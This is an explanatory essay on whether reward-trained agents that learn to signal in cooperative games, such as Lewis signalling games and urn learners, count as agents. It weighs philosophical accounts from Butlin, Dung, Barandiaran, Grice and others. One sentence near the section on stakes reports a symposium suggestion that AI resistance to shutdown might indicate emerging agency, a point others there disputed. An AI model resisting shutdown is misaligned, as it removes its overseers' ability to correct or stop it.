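# Agency in reinforcement-learning agents that communicate to cooperate

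## What reward-trained agents do when they learn to communicate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does, without showing it the right answer. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely. When researchers train several such systems together and score them on a joint result, the systems often start to signal. One emits a symbol that depends on what it has observed, another acts differently when that symbol arrives, and the joint score goes up. It is natural to describe this as agents telling each other things in order to get something done, but the same facts also fit a description in which training raised the score, the signals helped to raise it, and nothing in the systems pursued anything.

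A system trained this way is called an RL agent, a technical term that doesn't assume the system has agency. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and is now usually a neural network. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a single step is a = π(z), where z is the agent's internal state, π is the policy, and a is the action. The environment then produces a new observation, which updates z. The environment also has its own state, which the observation may not reveal. This is called partial observation, and it makes signals useful because one system may lack a fact that its partner has. A communication channel is any output of one system that another can observe and that affects the task only through the other's response. Lighting a lamp that a partner can see may count as communication if the lamp has no other effect on the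 task, but pressing a switch that opens a door does not. With a shared reward, both systems receive the same number, so neither gains by misleading the other.

### The smallest case, worked by hand

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis introduced a game that involves a very simple form of communication. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on artificial agents that develop their own codes, and credits Lewis's game with shaping the whole field.

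In the smallest version of the game, a fair coin sets the state of the world to 1 or 2. A sender observes the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both win if the act matches the state. Four of the eight possible plays win: 1A1 (state 1, signal A, act 1), 1B1, 2A2 and 2B2. If both players choose at random, all eight plays are equally likely and they win half the time. They win every time if they share the code "A for 1 and B for 2" or its reverse. Lewis called each of these perfect codes a signalling system. Nothing in the rules favours one code over the other, and the players cannot confer.

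In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed a simple form of learning in which a sender and a receiver draw balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. Each player draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state or signal, sends the signal or performs the act it represents, and puts it back. After a win, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. After a loss, the urns stay the same.

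Suppose the first win is 1A1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, so its chance of sending A in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the receiver's chance of answering A with act 1. The pair's chance of success in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 11/18. In state 2 it falls from 1/2 to 5/12, because the sender still sends A half the time and the receiver now answers A with act 2 only a third of the time. The average is 37/72, about 51.4 per cent.

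That is hardly a language. What turns the small lean into a code is the way later wins fall. Write a and b for the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's state-1 urn, and c and d for the same numbers in its state-2 urn. (The receiver's urns hold matching numbers, since every win adds a ball on both sides.) In these terms, the formula that Argiento and colleagues derived for the chance of success is

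1/2 + (ad − bc)² / (2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The added term is never negative, so no run of luck can push the pair below chance. It is zero exactly when the sender's mix of signals is the same in both states. Applying the formula to the play that follows a first win with 1A1 gives these possibilities:

| Next play | Chance of it | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1A1 again | 16/72 | 53.1% |
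| 2B2 | 9/72 | 55.6% |
| 1B1 | 6/72 | 50% |
| 2A2 | 6/72 | 50% |
| a loss | 35/72 | 51.4% (unchanged) |

Wins that fit the code "A for 1, B for 2" come up in 25 cases out of 72, and wins that cancel the head start in only 12, so the head start tends to grow. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of wins tends to 100 per cent and one of the two codes results, each being equally likely. To do so, they had to show that the urns do not converge to the game's "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal.

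In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game a thousand times, with a million plays per run. The success rate typically ended above 99.9 per cent. Three runs were still below 80 per cent after a million plays, but they reached similar success with more plays.

The guarantee is narrow, though. With three states, three signals and three acts, 9.6 per cent of Barrett's runs failed to reach 80 per cent success, and with eight of each, 59.4 per cent failed. The failed three-state runs succeeded about two-thirds of the time, because two states shared one signal while the other two signals both stood for the remaining state. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* contains a proof that, in the general case, the expected payoff still rises on average and settles, but it can settle at imperfect codes of this sort. Even in the two-state game, learning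 can fail if one state is more common than the other. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the receiver sometimes ended up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more common state.

So two learners that are just urns of balls can go from random signals to a reliable shared code when they share a reward. Task success alone therefore cannot show agency. If the urns count as agents in some minimal sense, then agency is so easy to achieve that finding it in a larger system would be unsurprising. Failure does not count against agency either, since two people who cannot confer may also settle on a poor convention and find it hard to leave.

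### From urns to neural networks

Deep multi-agent learning keeps this arrangement and replaces the urns with neural networks. In one game described by Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the sender receives two photographs from a stock of about 500 categories, one of them marked, and emits a single symbol; the receiver must pick out the marked photograph, and training adjusts both networks together on the reward alone. The symbols mean nothing at the start, which is why researchers call the result emergent communication. (Language-model agents differ here, since they start out with a human language.)

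In joint training, the type of communication channel bears directly on agency. If the channel carries continuous numbers, training can send corrections from the receiver back through the message and into the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the pair is then equivalent to one large network with the message as an inner layer. Discrete symbols block these corrections, so each network learns only from the reward and treats the other as part of its environment. Lazaridou and Baroni regard this bottleneck as what makes such simulations genuinely "multi-agent". The type of channel should probably be established before asking whether the sender is an agent, because with a continuous channel it is not obvious that the sender is separate from the receiver.

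### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of these systems tend to conflate three questions: whether information is being passed, whether it is passed to serve a goal, and whether that goal is the system's own.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) uses a standard measure of the information in a signal, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a state's probability given the signal and its prior probability. Before any learning, the ratio is 1 and the signal carries no information. After a single win with 1A1, the average is about 0.02 bits. In a finished two-state code, the signal raises the probability of the right state from 1/2 to 1, so the ratio is 2 and the signal carries one bit. Experimenters who work with neural networks usually check whether messages carry information (positive signalling) and whether they change what the receiver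 does (positive listening), and the urns meet both criteria.

It is harder to say whether the agents pass information in order to achieve a goal. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine retells the urn game with a sexton who hangs lanterns to warn the American colonists whether the British are invading by land or by sea. A real sexton would hang two lanterns because he wanted the colonists to be ready and expected the lanterns to get them ready. On the philosopher Paul Grice's stricter account of communication, he would also want them to recognise that aim. The sexton in the urn game hangs two lanterns because balls marked for two lanterns were added to the urn after earlier successes. The colonists would see the same lanterns either way. The urn's signal is still "for" something in the sense that a heartbeat is for moving blood, since it is there because of what earlier signals brought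 about. Much of the disagreement is over whether that is enough for agency.

The people who wrote the rules of the urn game chose its goal when they decided that a matching act counts as a win. If they had rewarded mismatches, the same urns would have settled just as readily on a code that produces mismatches. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent". This is a sensible convention for engineering, but it gives every RL agent a goal by definition, including the urns, so it doesn't help decide whether any of them has a goal of its own.

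Engineers use "autonomous" just as freely. When Peters and colleagues write that agents "autonomously" develop a form of communication, they mean that no programmer supplied the code. In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Williams (2006) built tribes of simulated creatures, or "animats", which search for numbered bricks, carry them home and stack them in order to make a tower. The dissertation calls them "autonomous because they each contain their own neural decision-making engine". Each animat has one network that selects its behaviour and another that selects its signals, and both learn from the animat's score. Williams chose the goal of building towers, decided what earned points, and designed the signals, which include commands and reports of where objects are. Information about the bricks certainly passes between animats, but the networks learned from the score when to send it, so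 this case does no more than the urn game to settle the question of purpose. "Autonomous" here means only that no central program makes the moves. By that standard the two players in the urn game are also autonomous, since each has its own urns.

The agency worth debating is minimal agency, which lies above that level and well below human agency. It means acting for a goal, without necessarily being conscious, reflective or responsible. A rat that presses a lever to get food plausibly has it, though nobody holds the rat responsible for its actions. Showing that an RL agent has minimal agency would not settle whether it feels anything or could fairly be blamed.

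### Choosing by habit and choosing by prediction

The distinction between model-free and model-based reinforcement learning looks as though it might separate acting for a goal from merely having a useful disposition. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe both kinds of method in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A model-free method chooses actions using a stored policy or learned estimates of how much reward each action tends to bring. A model-based method uses a model of the environment to predict what each action would lead to, then chooses based on those predictions. Sutton and Barto match model-free methods with what psychologists call habit, and model-based methods with what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour.

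The urns are model-free. Their contents sum up past wins, and the sender has no record of what the receiver does on signal A. A model-based sender would have such a record ("A leads to act 1, B leads to act 2") and would send A in state 1 because it predicted act 1. After a million plays, an observer couldn't tell the two senders apart by watching them win. If the receiver then suddenly switched its responses to the two signals, the model-based sender could observe a few of the new responses, correct its predictions and change signals. The urn sender would keep drawing A in state 1, because that urn holds around half a million A balls. Since a loss removes nothing from the urn, a long run of losses would leave the sender exactly as likely to send A as before.

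This makes model-based choice attractive as a sign of minimal agency, but not as a definition of it. Sutton and Barto point out that one system can use both kinds of method, and that psychologists do not all accept the planning explanation of the animal experiments behind the pairing. A model-based sender can also plan towards a reward that someone else chose, so the distinction helps us judge whether a signal is for a goal, but hardly helps us judge whose goal it is. With large neural networks the label may mislead, because "model-free" describes the training algorithm. A network trained this way could still have learned to predict its partner's responses, and finding out requires testing its behaviour in new conditions or examining its internals.

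## Philosophical arguments over whether this is agency or only optimisation

Testing whether a network pursues a goal requires an account of what pursuing a goal is. Philosophers have several accounts and disagree even about very simple systems, so it helps to apply each account to the same three senders, all of which learn from a reward they share with their partners. The urn sender plays Lewis's game, in which each round is separate. A multi-move sender plays a longer game, in which the partner's response to one signal changes what the sender observes before it sends another. A planning sender also plays the longer game, but it learns how its partner responds to each signal and looks ahead before choosing one.

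### Actions caused by beliefs and desires

Most philosophers of action start from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard theory, on which an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states, usually a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view. Many philosophers now count intentions as a further kind of state. The real sexton, who hangs two lanterns to get the colonists ready, fits the theory well.

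The urn sender has nothing that could play the roles of belief and desire, which can change independently. If the sexton sides with the British, he may stop wanting the colonists to be ready while still believing what he did about lanterns. If the urn for state 1 holds 300 A balls, that number shows only that A has been rewarded in state 1. It doesn't separate what A leads to from how good that is. A planning sender stores its predictions about its partner separately from the values of outcomes, so an engineer could edit either without changing the other.

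Whether these stores amount to a belief and a desire depends on one's view of mental states. For Daniel Dennett, it is enough that attributing such states successfully predicts behaviour. Realists require internal states that actually have the right content, and Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for the standard theory, thought only creatures with language had them. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. *Instrumental Robots* uses a functionalist test from the philosophers List and Pettit, which requires a system to have states that depict how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to intervene when the two don't match. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero probably passes, and a planning sender would too, though *Instrumental Robots* also stresses that the test is easy to pass. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) says that an agent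 must be able to model what the outcomes of its actions would be. The urn sender can't do that, and a multi-move sender may or may not have learned to.

The standard theory also helps distinguish sending a signal from communicating. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you intentionally turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar. A planning sender could likewise send a signal intentionally without intending to communicate. If its model contains only "A in state 1 is followed by a win", it sends A in order to win, but its purpose doesn't involve its partner. If its model contains "A makes my partner choose act 1, and act 1 wins", it sends A to get that response from its partner, which is much closer to a communicative intention. Both models produce the same signals as long as the partner keeps to the code.

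Even a suitable model has to cause the signal in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The idea of loosening his grip unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His mental states caused the movement that would satisfy them, but he didn't let go on purpose. Similarly, researchers who find something like a goal inside a network must also show that the network uses it to choose its signals.

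The standard theory may be too demanding for simple systems. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin with intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary forms. A bacterium has no beliefs or desires in the usual sense, but many people would say that it does things. Defenders can accept this if they treat the theory as an account of intentional agency only, which leaves room for a more basic kind.

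### Norms that come from staying alive

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for that basic kind of agency in the simplest living systems. They say an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings. It must also be the source of its own activity, which makes its interaction with the environment asymmetrical, and it must regulate that activity by norms. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adapts its coupling with the environment and so helps to sustain itself. A bacterium that swims away from a poison qualifies without needing to represent its goal, because moving away is better for it by a standard that comes from its own continued existence.

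*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that Clémence Bergerot, who studies agency and reinforcement learning, applied nearly the same conditions to RL agents at a symposium in May 2026. She found rudimentary forms of all three, each with limits.

The senders support her argument. Researchers give them their individuality by deciding which weights belong to which player, and with a continuous channel even that boundary is doubtful. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that people can measure agency only relative to a chosen frame. The senders have some asymmetry because they influence their partners, but the urn sender never starts an exchange, since it waits for a coin toss. Bergerot mentioned that researchers can measure empowerment, which is how much control an agent has over its environment. A high value would strengthen the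 case for asymmetry but not the case for norms, because a system can have a great deal of control without using it to pursue a goal.

The senders do worst on norms. The rule that a matching act wins is a standard for their behaviour, but the experimenters wrote it, and the senders' own existence does not depend on it.

### Butlin's argument from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a five-step argument defending the field's habit of calling reward-trained systems agents. The argument does not require that they be alive.

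1. Agents pursue goals, so their activity can go well or badly by some standard. This isn't sufficient for agency, because a heart can also work well or badly.
2. The philosopher Fred Dretske added a requirement about learning. A bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty and comes to peck at red pellets in particular. On Dretske's view the bird now acts, because an internal state that tracks red pellets causes the pecking, and the bird learned this link partly because the state tracks them.
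3. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets Dretske's requirement. An internal pattern that tracks pandas causes the output "panda", and training preserved that link because the pattern tracks pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything, so the requirement is too weak.
4. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training procedure supplies the correct answer for every input, and its answers never affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a score, and its output helps to determine its next input. To score well over a whole episode, it has to learn which outputs put it in a position to earn more later.
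5. An agent is therefore a system that has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, which means their contribution to later success.

Q-learning, a common model-free method, shows how a process can be sensitive in this way. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after output a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

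R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best output there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a multi-move sender can begin with signal A or signal B. If it sends B, its partner picks up a nearby brick for 1 point and the episode ends. If it sends A, the partner walks to another room, which earns nothing, but signal C then makes the partner pick up a brick worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half of the error. The first time the sender tries A and then C, its estimate for A stays at 0 and its estimate for C rises to 5. The second time, the error for A is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for A rises to 2.25. The estimate for B can never exceed 1. After two attempts, the sender rates A above B because A leads to the 10-point brick, even though A itself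 earns nothing.

Surprisingly, the urn sender would not count as an agent on Butlin's account. He says that systems for solving "bandit" problems, which involve choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Similarly, the urn sender's signal affects whether the current play wins, but a coin toss determines what it sees next. The same reasoning applies to the sender in Lazaridou and Baroni's photograph game, if each pair of photographs is independent of the last. So some of the best-known demonstrations of emergent communication would contain no agents, even though reward shaped every signal in them.

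Butlin can still say that the urn sender's signals are for something. He follows a common view in the philosophy of biology, on which a trait has a function if it exists because of its past effects. This is why the heart has the function of pumping blood, and why the mix of balls in an urn has the function of producing matches. A goal belongs to a whole system and requires a learning process that uses information about where outputs lead. The urn sender's signals therefore have a function, though the sender has no goal. This description is more exact than "mere optimisation", and it explains why it seems natural to say what a signal is for in cases where it seems wrong to say what the sender wants.

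A small change can turn a function into a goal, though. If the urns play the game with two moves, and a ball is added for every draw that led to a success, the first signal becomes more likely when it leads to situations in which later signals win. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although it only averages the total reward that followed each output, without recording which states the outputs led to. The two-move urns appear to qualify on the same grounds. This is probably better taken as showing that minimal agency in Butlin's sense is a very modest property than as a reason to reject his account. Butlin says that his notion of a goal isn't the one psychologists use when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit.

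### Acting for reasons, and agency in degrees

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that RL systems in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search forward are also capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, sets out the reasoning. A model-based system represents which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and it uses this information to choose its actions. Given the system's goals, such facts count in favour of some actions over others, and a system that acts on facts which count in favour of its actions is acting for reasons.

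A planning sender might represent the fact that signal A gets its partner to open a door. If the sender wants the door open (in whatever sense it wants anything), this fact is a reason to send A, and the sender sends A because it represents the fact. The urn sender also sends A, because A has worked before, but it represents no fact about what A does.

Dung replies that Butlin has described a form of control, and that acting for reasons requires more. Human brains compute the likely outcomes of movements in ways that people can neither experience nor reflect on, and if such computation were sufficient, the behaviour it drives would count as intentional action. Dung proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs that it can combine freely and revise in light of evidence, and if it can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He offers this as a sufficient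 condition and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in a less sophisticated way. If reflection were necessary, most animals would not act for reasons either. Butlin and Dung could agree on everything a planning sender does and still disagree about whether to call it acting for reasons.

Dung's own account replaces the yes-or-no question with five scales. He doesn't discuss signalling games, but his definitions suggest roughly these positions for two of the senders:

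| Scale | What it measures | Urn sender | Planning sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations; at the high end, choosing by predicted outcomes | Very low once trained, since it barely adjusts if its partner's code changes | High |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Learns its code, but waits for each coin toss | Learns its code and keeps acting through an episode |
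| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone else's mediation | None | None, if it only signals |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to later benefits, over longer or shorter periods | None | Some, depending on how far it looks ahead |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | None | Probably none |

In the row for efficacy, a sender that can only send messages scores zero however well it plans, because its messages affect the task only through the receiver's response. Dung accepts a similar result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He regards them as agents who score high on every other scale but have diminished agency overall. Scoring the sender and receiver together would restore efficacy, but the agent being assessed would then be the pair.

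Accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree are now common. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning from feedback, and would call a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent with a low profile across them. Facal reports that at the 2026 symposium the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency. Such accounts let researchers compare senders without first agreeing on where agency begins, but they do little to answer critics who think a sender could score well on most of the scales and still be only a product of optimisation. This objection has several versions, which need different replies.

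### The reward is the designers' goal

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre told the same symposium that an agent must pursue its own ends, and that current AI systems pursue ends which people assign to them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty made a related point with Aristotle's distinction between nature and craft. Living things have a source of purpose within them, while artefacts get their purposes from whoever makes or uses them, so on this view a sender has only the goals that people give it.

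But a goal can come from outside and still belong to the system that pursues it. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay that treats the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner, attributes animals' innate reward functions to evolution, and a rat didn't choose to like food. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, the goals that arise from a rat's hunger wouldn't be its own, and the same would be true of people. Sebo cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they pursue.

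Defenders of the objection can answer that evolution, unlike a designer, has no goals, so when a rat looks for food the goal can only be the rat's. When a sender helps to build a tower, its designers already want the tower, and there is no need to attribute that goal to the sender as well. Selective breeding shows that this reply isn't decisive. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd their sheep, but a dog that circles round to cut off a stray is still pursuing a goal. The farmer's goal explains why the dog has its own, and the two can coexist.

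*Interrogating artificial agency* responds to the objection that machine agency is parasitic on human agency by arguing that even a parasitic agent can act. This seems right for minimal agency, but the objection has more force against stronger claims, such as that a system is self-governing or responsible for what it does. Chai and Railton add that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, though the general idea of agency doesn't require this. Natural agents form and revise their final goals as well as their plans.

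As a claim about who owns a goal, the objection is conceptual, since people can agree on every fact about the sender and still disagree. Observation could refute a related claim, that the sender pursues only what its designers intended. Suppose that during training the best bricks always lay near a lamp, and that the trained sender keeps directing its partner to lamps when the bricks are elsewhere, taking new routes when the old ones are blocked. The designers never wanted lamps, so on this claim the behaviour has no goal, yet attributing one might be the best way to predict it. The new routes would be the important evidence, since a habit could also persist after the bricks had moved.

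### The system has nothing at stake

Losing a play does the urn sender no harm, which philosophers who trace agency to biological self-maintenance consider a strong reason to deny that it is an agent. Xabier Barandiaran told the symposium that outcomes matter to genuine agents, which keep themselves going by interacting with their environment, and that contemporary AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency. The account in Barandiaran (2025), *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, begins with protocells that sustain themselves and extends to human autonomy. It gives a central place to systems far from equilibrium, which fall apart unless matter and energy keep flowing through them, as a cell decays when it stops working. A trained sender can be stored on a disk for ten years and still play exactly as it did before.

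Making a sender's continued existence depend on its success would hardly turn it into an agent. Engineers could easily set up such a dependence by deleting any sender whose success rate falls below 60 per cent and copying the others. But supporters of the biological view can point out that this rule operates from outside, whereas a cell's own activity rebuilds the cell. A robot that repaired itself and found its own energy would be a better candidate, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly leave room for agents that aren't living organisms. Their view therefore excludes today's senders but not machines in principle.

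The self-maintenance view has more difficulty explaining what makes a particular signal goal-directed. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies from it, and Pacific salmon die after swimming upstream to spawn. These animals act for something, but their actions end the self-maintaining organisation that is supposed to supply the norm for those actions. A defender can reply that the conditions apply to the whole organism and not to each act. But then something else has to explain what makes an individual act goal-directed. An obvious candidate is sensitivity to the act's effects, which a trained sender might have.

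This version of the objection is the least likely to deny that animals are agents. It counts insects, rats and people as agents whether they act from instinct, habit or deliberation. It also includes bacteria, which Butlin's learning requirement would exclude if they don't learn in his sense. So the biological account of "minimal agency" and Butlin's account of it can lead to opposite conclusions about both a bacterium and a multi-move sender.

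No experiment on signalling could settle that disagreement, because it is about whether agency requires self-maintenance. Whether a system maintains itself can be observed, and nobody disputes that the senders don't. Some participants at the symposium suggested that apparent resistance to shutdown might be a sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone couldn't justify attributing real desires. On the biological account, too, resisting shutdown would be little evidence of agency unless it was part of how the system sustained itself.

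### Agency without intelligence

One can also reverse Barandiaran's phrase and hold that artificial systems have agency without intelligence. On this view, a sender can act, learn from the results and achieve things without understanding any of it. Someone who holds this view accepts most of what defenders of minimal agency claim, and objects only to inferring a mind from successful action.

*Interrogating artificial agency* describes an argument that goes further and denies that artificial systems have agency, because actions require reasons, reasons require understanding, and these systems don't understand anything. One reply is that primitive actions may not require reasons or a mind. This is easy to accept for animals. Few people would deny that a spider acts when it builds a web to catch flies, even though it knows nothing about nutrition. Requiring understanding of a multi-move sender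 but not of the spider would be inconsistent, unless some other difference between them justified it.

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher of mind and language who also spoke at the symposium, thinks that large language models lack agency in any meaningful sense. She argued that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they resemble agents because they reproduce patterns in human language. Her argument is stronger for language models than for the senders described here. A language model can produce "I'll open the door so that you can get through" because people write such sentences. A sender that starts with meaningless symbols has no human examples of purposeful talk to reproduce, so if its signals look purposeful, the explanation must lie in the task, the training or the observer.

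Chai and Railton doubt that agency and intelligence can be separated so neatly. In their view, acting is a way of learning, because every action tests an expectation about the world. They cite AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers said that it improved as they removed human input. Experimenters can test the claim of "agency without intelligence" if intelligence means solving problems flexibly, because a sender without it should do badly once the situation differs from training. The claim implies nothing about signals if intelligence instead means a kind of understanding that needn't affect behaviour.

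### The finished policy only executes what it learned

Once training ends, the reward no longer changes the network's weights. Critics say that training was a search for a high score and that the finished sender is a set of dispositions produced by that search. The word "agent" is not evidence against this view, because computer scientists used it for such systems long before deep learning, without examining how any particular network worked. Calling the trained system a policy leaves open whether it is an agent. It might plan or represent a goal, but someone would have to investigate to find out.

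Butlin thinks an output is an action because of the learning process that produced it, so a system becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one when it can no longer learn. He compares AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither reasons much before producing an output, so they are hard to tell apart under a theory based only on what happens at that moment. They differ in how they were trained, because DQN selects an output based on what similar outputs led to later, while AlexNet's training never took later inputs into account.

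Butlin accepts that if agency depends on learning history, two networks can behave identically and only one of them be an agent. Suppose someone records the signal a multi-move sender would send in every situation, then trains a second network by supervised learning until it sends exactly the same signals. Butlin says the mimic isn't an agent, because its own learning process was insensitive to the signals' consequences. Yet if someone copied the original's weights to another computer, the copy would presumably still be an agent. It isn't obvious why copying the weights should preserve agency when copying the behaviour doesn't. Dung wants an account of agency to be largely neutral about origins, and his test for minimal goal-directedness concerns behaviour, so the mimic and the original would get the same score. Observing the signals couldn't settle the disagreement between Butlin and Dung,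 because the mimic was trained to send the same signals as the original.

Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text. Butlin denies that they are agents at this stage, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Reinforcement learning over many steps could change his verdict, because earlier outputs would then affect later inputs and the reward would depend on the whole sequence.

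Frozen systems raise a different difficulty for the reward theory of desire, which holds that intrinsic desires are states of a reward-based learning system. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* explains the theory with a man called Louis, who is learning to dance. When his partner Ella smiles at a correct step, his representation of her smile makes a positive learning signal more likely, and that signal strengthens the link between what he saw and how he moved. A sender in training might have desires in this sense if some state of its own triggers the learning signal, though in most experiments a separate program computes the reward. After training, nothing triggers a learning signal, so the theory would seem to give a frozen sender no desires unless its supporters also appeal to the sender's history.

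The execution objection is too strong if it rules out every disposition that an earlier process installed. A newly hatched turtle heads for the sea because evolution shaped its ancestors, and a driver brakes from habit without considering the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the standard theory reply that habitual actions like the driver's usually serve the person's longer-term goals, such as getting to work. This reply covers many human habits but not the turtle's behaviour, and it covers a frozen sender only if the sender has some wider goal that its signalling habits serve.

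A more moderate version of the objection would count habits as agency only when the system can also adjust them according to what they achieve. If a sender only executes old dispositions, this version predicts that it will behave as the urn sender does when its receiver switches responses, and that it will keep signalling after the outcome becomes worthless, until someone retrains it. Psychologists use a test of this kind, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish habit from goal-directed action in animals.

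An agent with frozen weights can still adapt its behaviour. In the notation a = π(z), training fixes π, but the internal state z keeps changing with each observation. A sender that trained with many different partners could detect that a new partner uses the reverse code and switch signals within the same episode, with no change to its weights. A critic might reply that the sender is still only executing a disposition to switch that training installed. But no behaviour could count against this form of the objection, and it would apply equally to a rat that learns a new route to its food, since evolution installed the rat's ability to learn.

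## Tests taken from research on animal action and communication

Researchers cannot ask a chimpanzee why it holds out its hand, so they have to infer from an animal's behavior whether it signals for a purpose. Over several decades they have developed experiments and field criteria for doing this, many of which can also be applied to senders trained by reward. What a sender has to show depends on what one thinks communication requires, which ranges from a nested set of intentions to a history of useful effects.

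### How much of a mind communication takes

Grice's answer is the most demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, he holds that a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends it to produce a belief in her audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be the audience's reason for forming the belief. (For a request, the intended effect is an action.) Suppose Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones intends to produce a belief but hides that intention, so he hasn't told the detective anything. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) adds a variant in which the detective asks who could have done it, and the man silently accuses someone by looking the detective in the eye and throwing down that person's handkerchief,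 which they both recognise.

A planning sender that predicts "A makes my partner choose act 1" has at most the intention to produce an effect. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, describes a mouse in much the same position, which pushes a bar because it has learned that the experimenter will then give it food. The mouse acts to influence the experimenter but does nothing to make that aim plain, so on Gricean accounts it isn't communicating.

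Many philosophers and psychologists think this standard is too high even for people. Someone who says the coffee is ready would have to intend her hearer to believe that she intends to inform him, and ordinary talk seems much more automatic than that. Children communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but they usually don't pass tests of understanding false beliefs until three and a half or four, although some researchers think infants are sensitive to other people's mental states much earlier. Grice replied that he was giving a rational explanation of communication, not describing what goes on in speakers' heads. If so, a network might satisfy his account by producing the right signals in the right situations, whatever happened inside it. That would make his conditions easier to test but less informative about agency.

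Daniel Dennett proposed a series of levels that separ​ates the parts of Grice's standard. At the lowest level, a signal involves no mental states. At the next, first-order intentionality, the signaller signals in order to get a response. Only the higher levels involve representing another's mental states. Townsend, Koski and colleagues (2017), in *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, argue that biologists have been too preoccupied with the higher levels, and that they can establish whether an animal signals voluntarily and for a goal without first deciding whether it represents others' mental states. First-order intentionality is also the level that matters for minimal agency.

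Other accounts don't even require a goal. Ruth Millikan explains signs by their proper function, the effect that accounts for their continued use. People go on saying "dog" because the word has often enough drawn attention to facts about dogs, and in her view hearers rarely need to represent the speaker's intentions to understand it. Brian Skyrms used Lewis's game in *Signals* (2010) to study how meaning could arise among very simple players. His account requires still less, only that a signal carry information, as the urns' signals do once a code has formed.

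Palazzolo looks for an account of communication that covers both animals and people. Defining signals as products of biological evolution leaves out human languages, which people learn. Counting any transfer of information as communication is too broad, because it implies that black clouds communicate rain. Standard Gricean accounts exclude animals. She finds that Millikan's account and a similar one by Mitchell Green do better, because they require only that a signal exists in order to inform its receiver, which can come about through evolution, learning or deliberate intention. She adds that neither account tracks the psychological mechanism behind a signal.

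The urn sender communicates on this functional view, since its signals have a function even though it has no goal. (A strict reading would exclude the urns, because Millikan writes about signs that biological systems produce.) An argument that these systems are agents because they communicate therefore also needs evidence of a goal behind the signals.

### Bonard's method and the problem of shortcuts

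Bonard thinks AI systems trivially communicate in the broad biological sense. To test whether they can also do so in Grice's sense, he proposes listing the mental capacities required by the best theory of human communication, finding experiments that detect those capacities, and running the experiments on the machine. Results like those of humans would be evidence of genuine communication. People already judge each other this way, without knowing how brains work.

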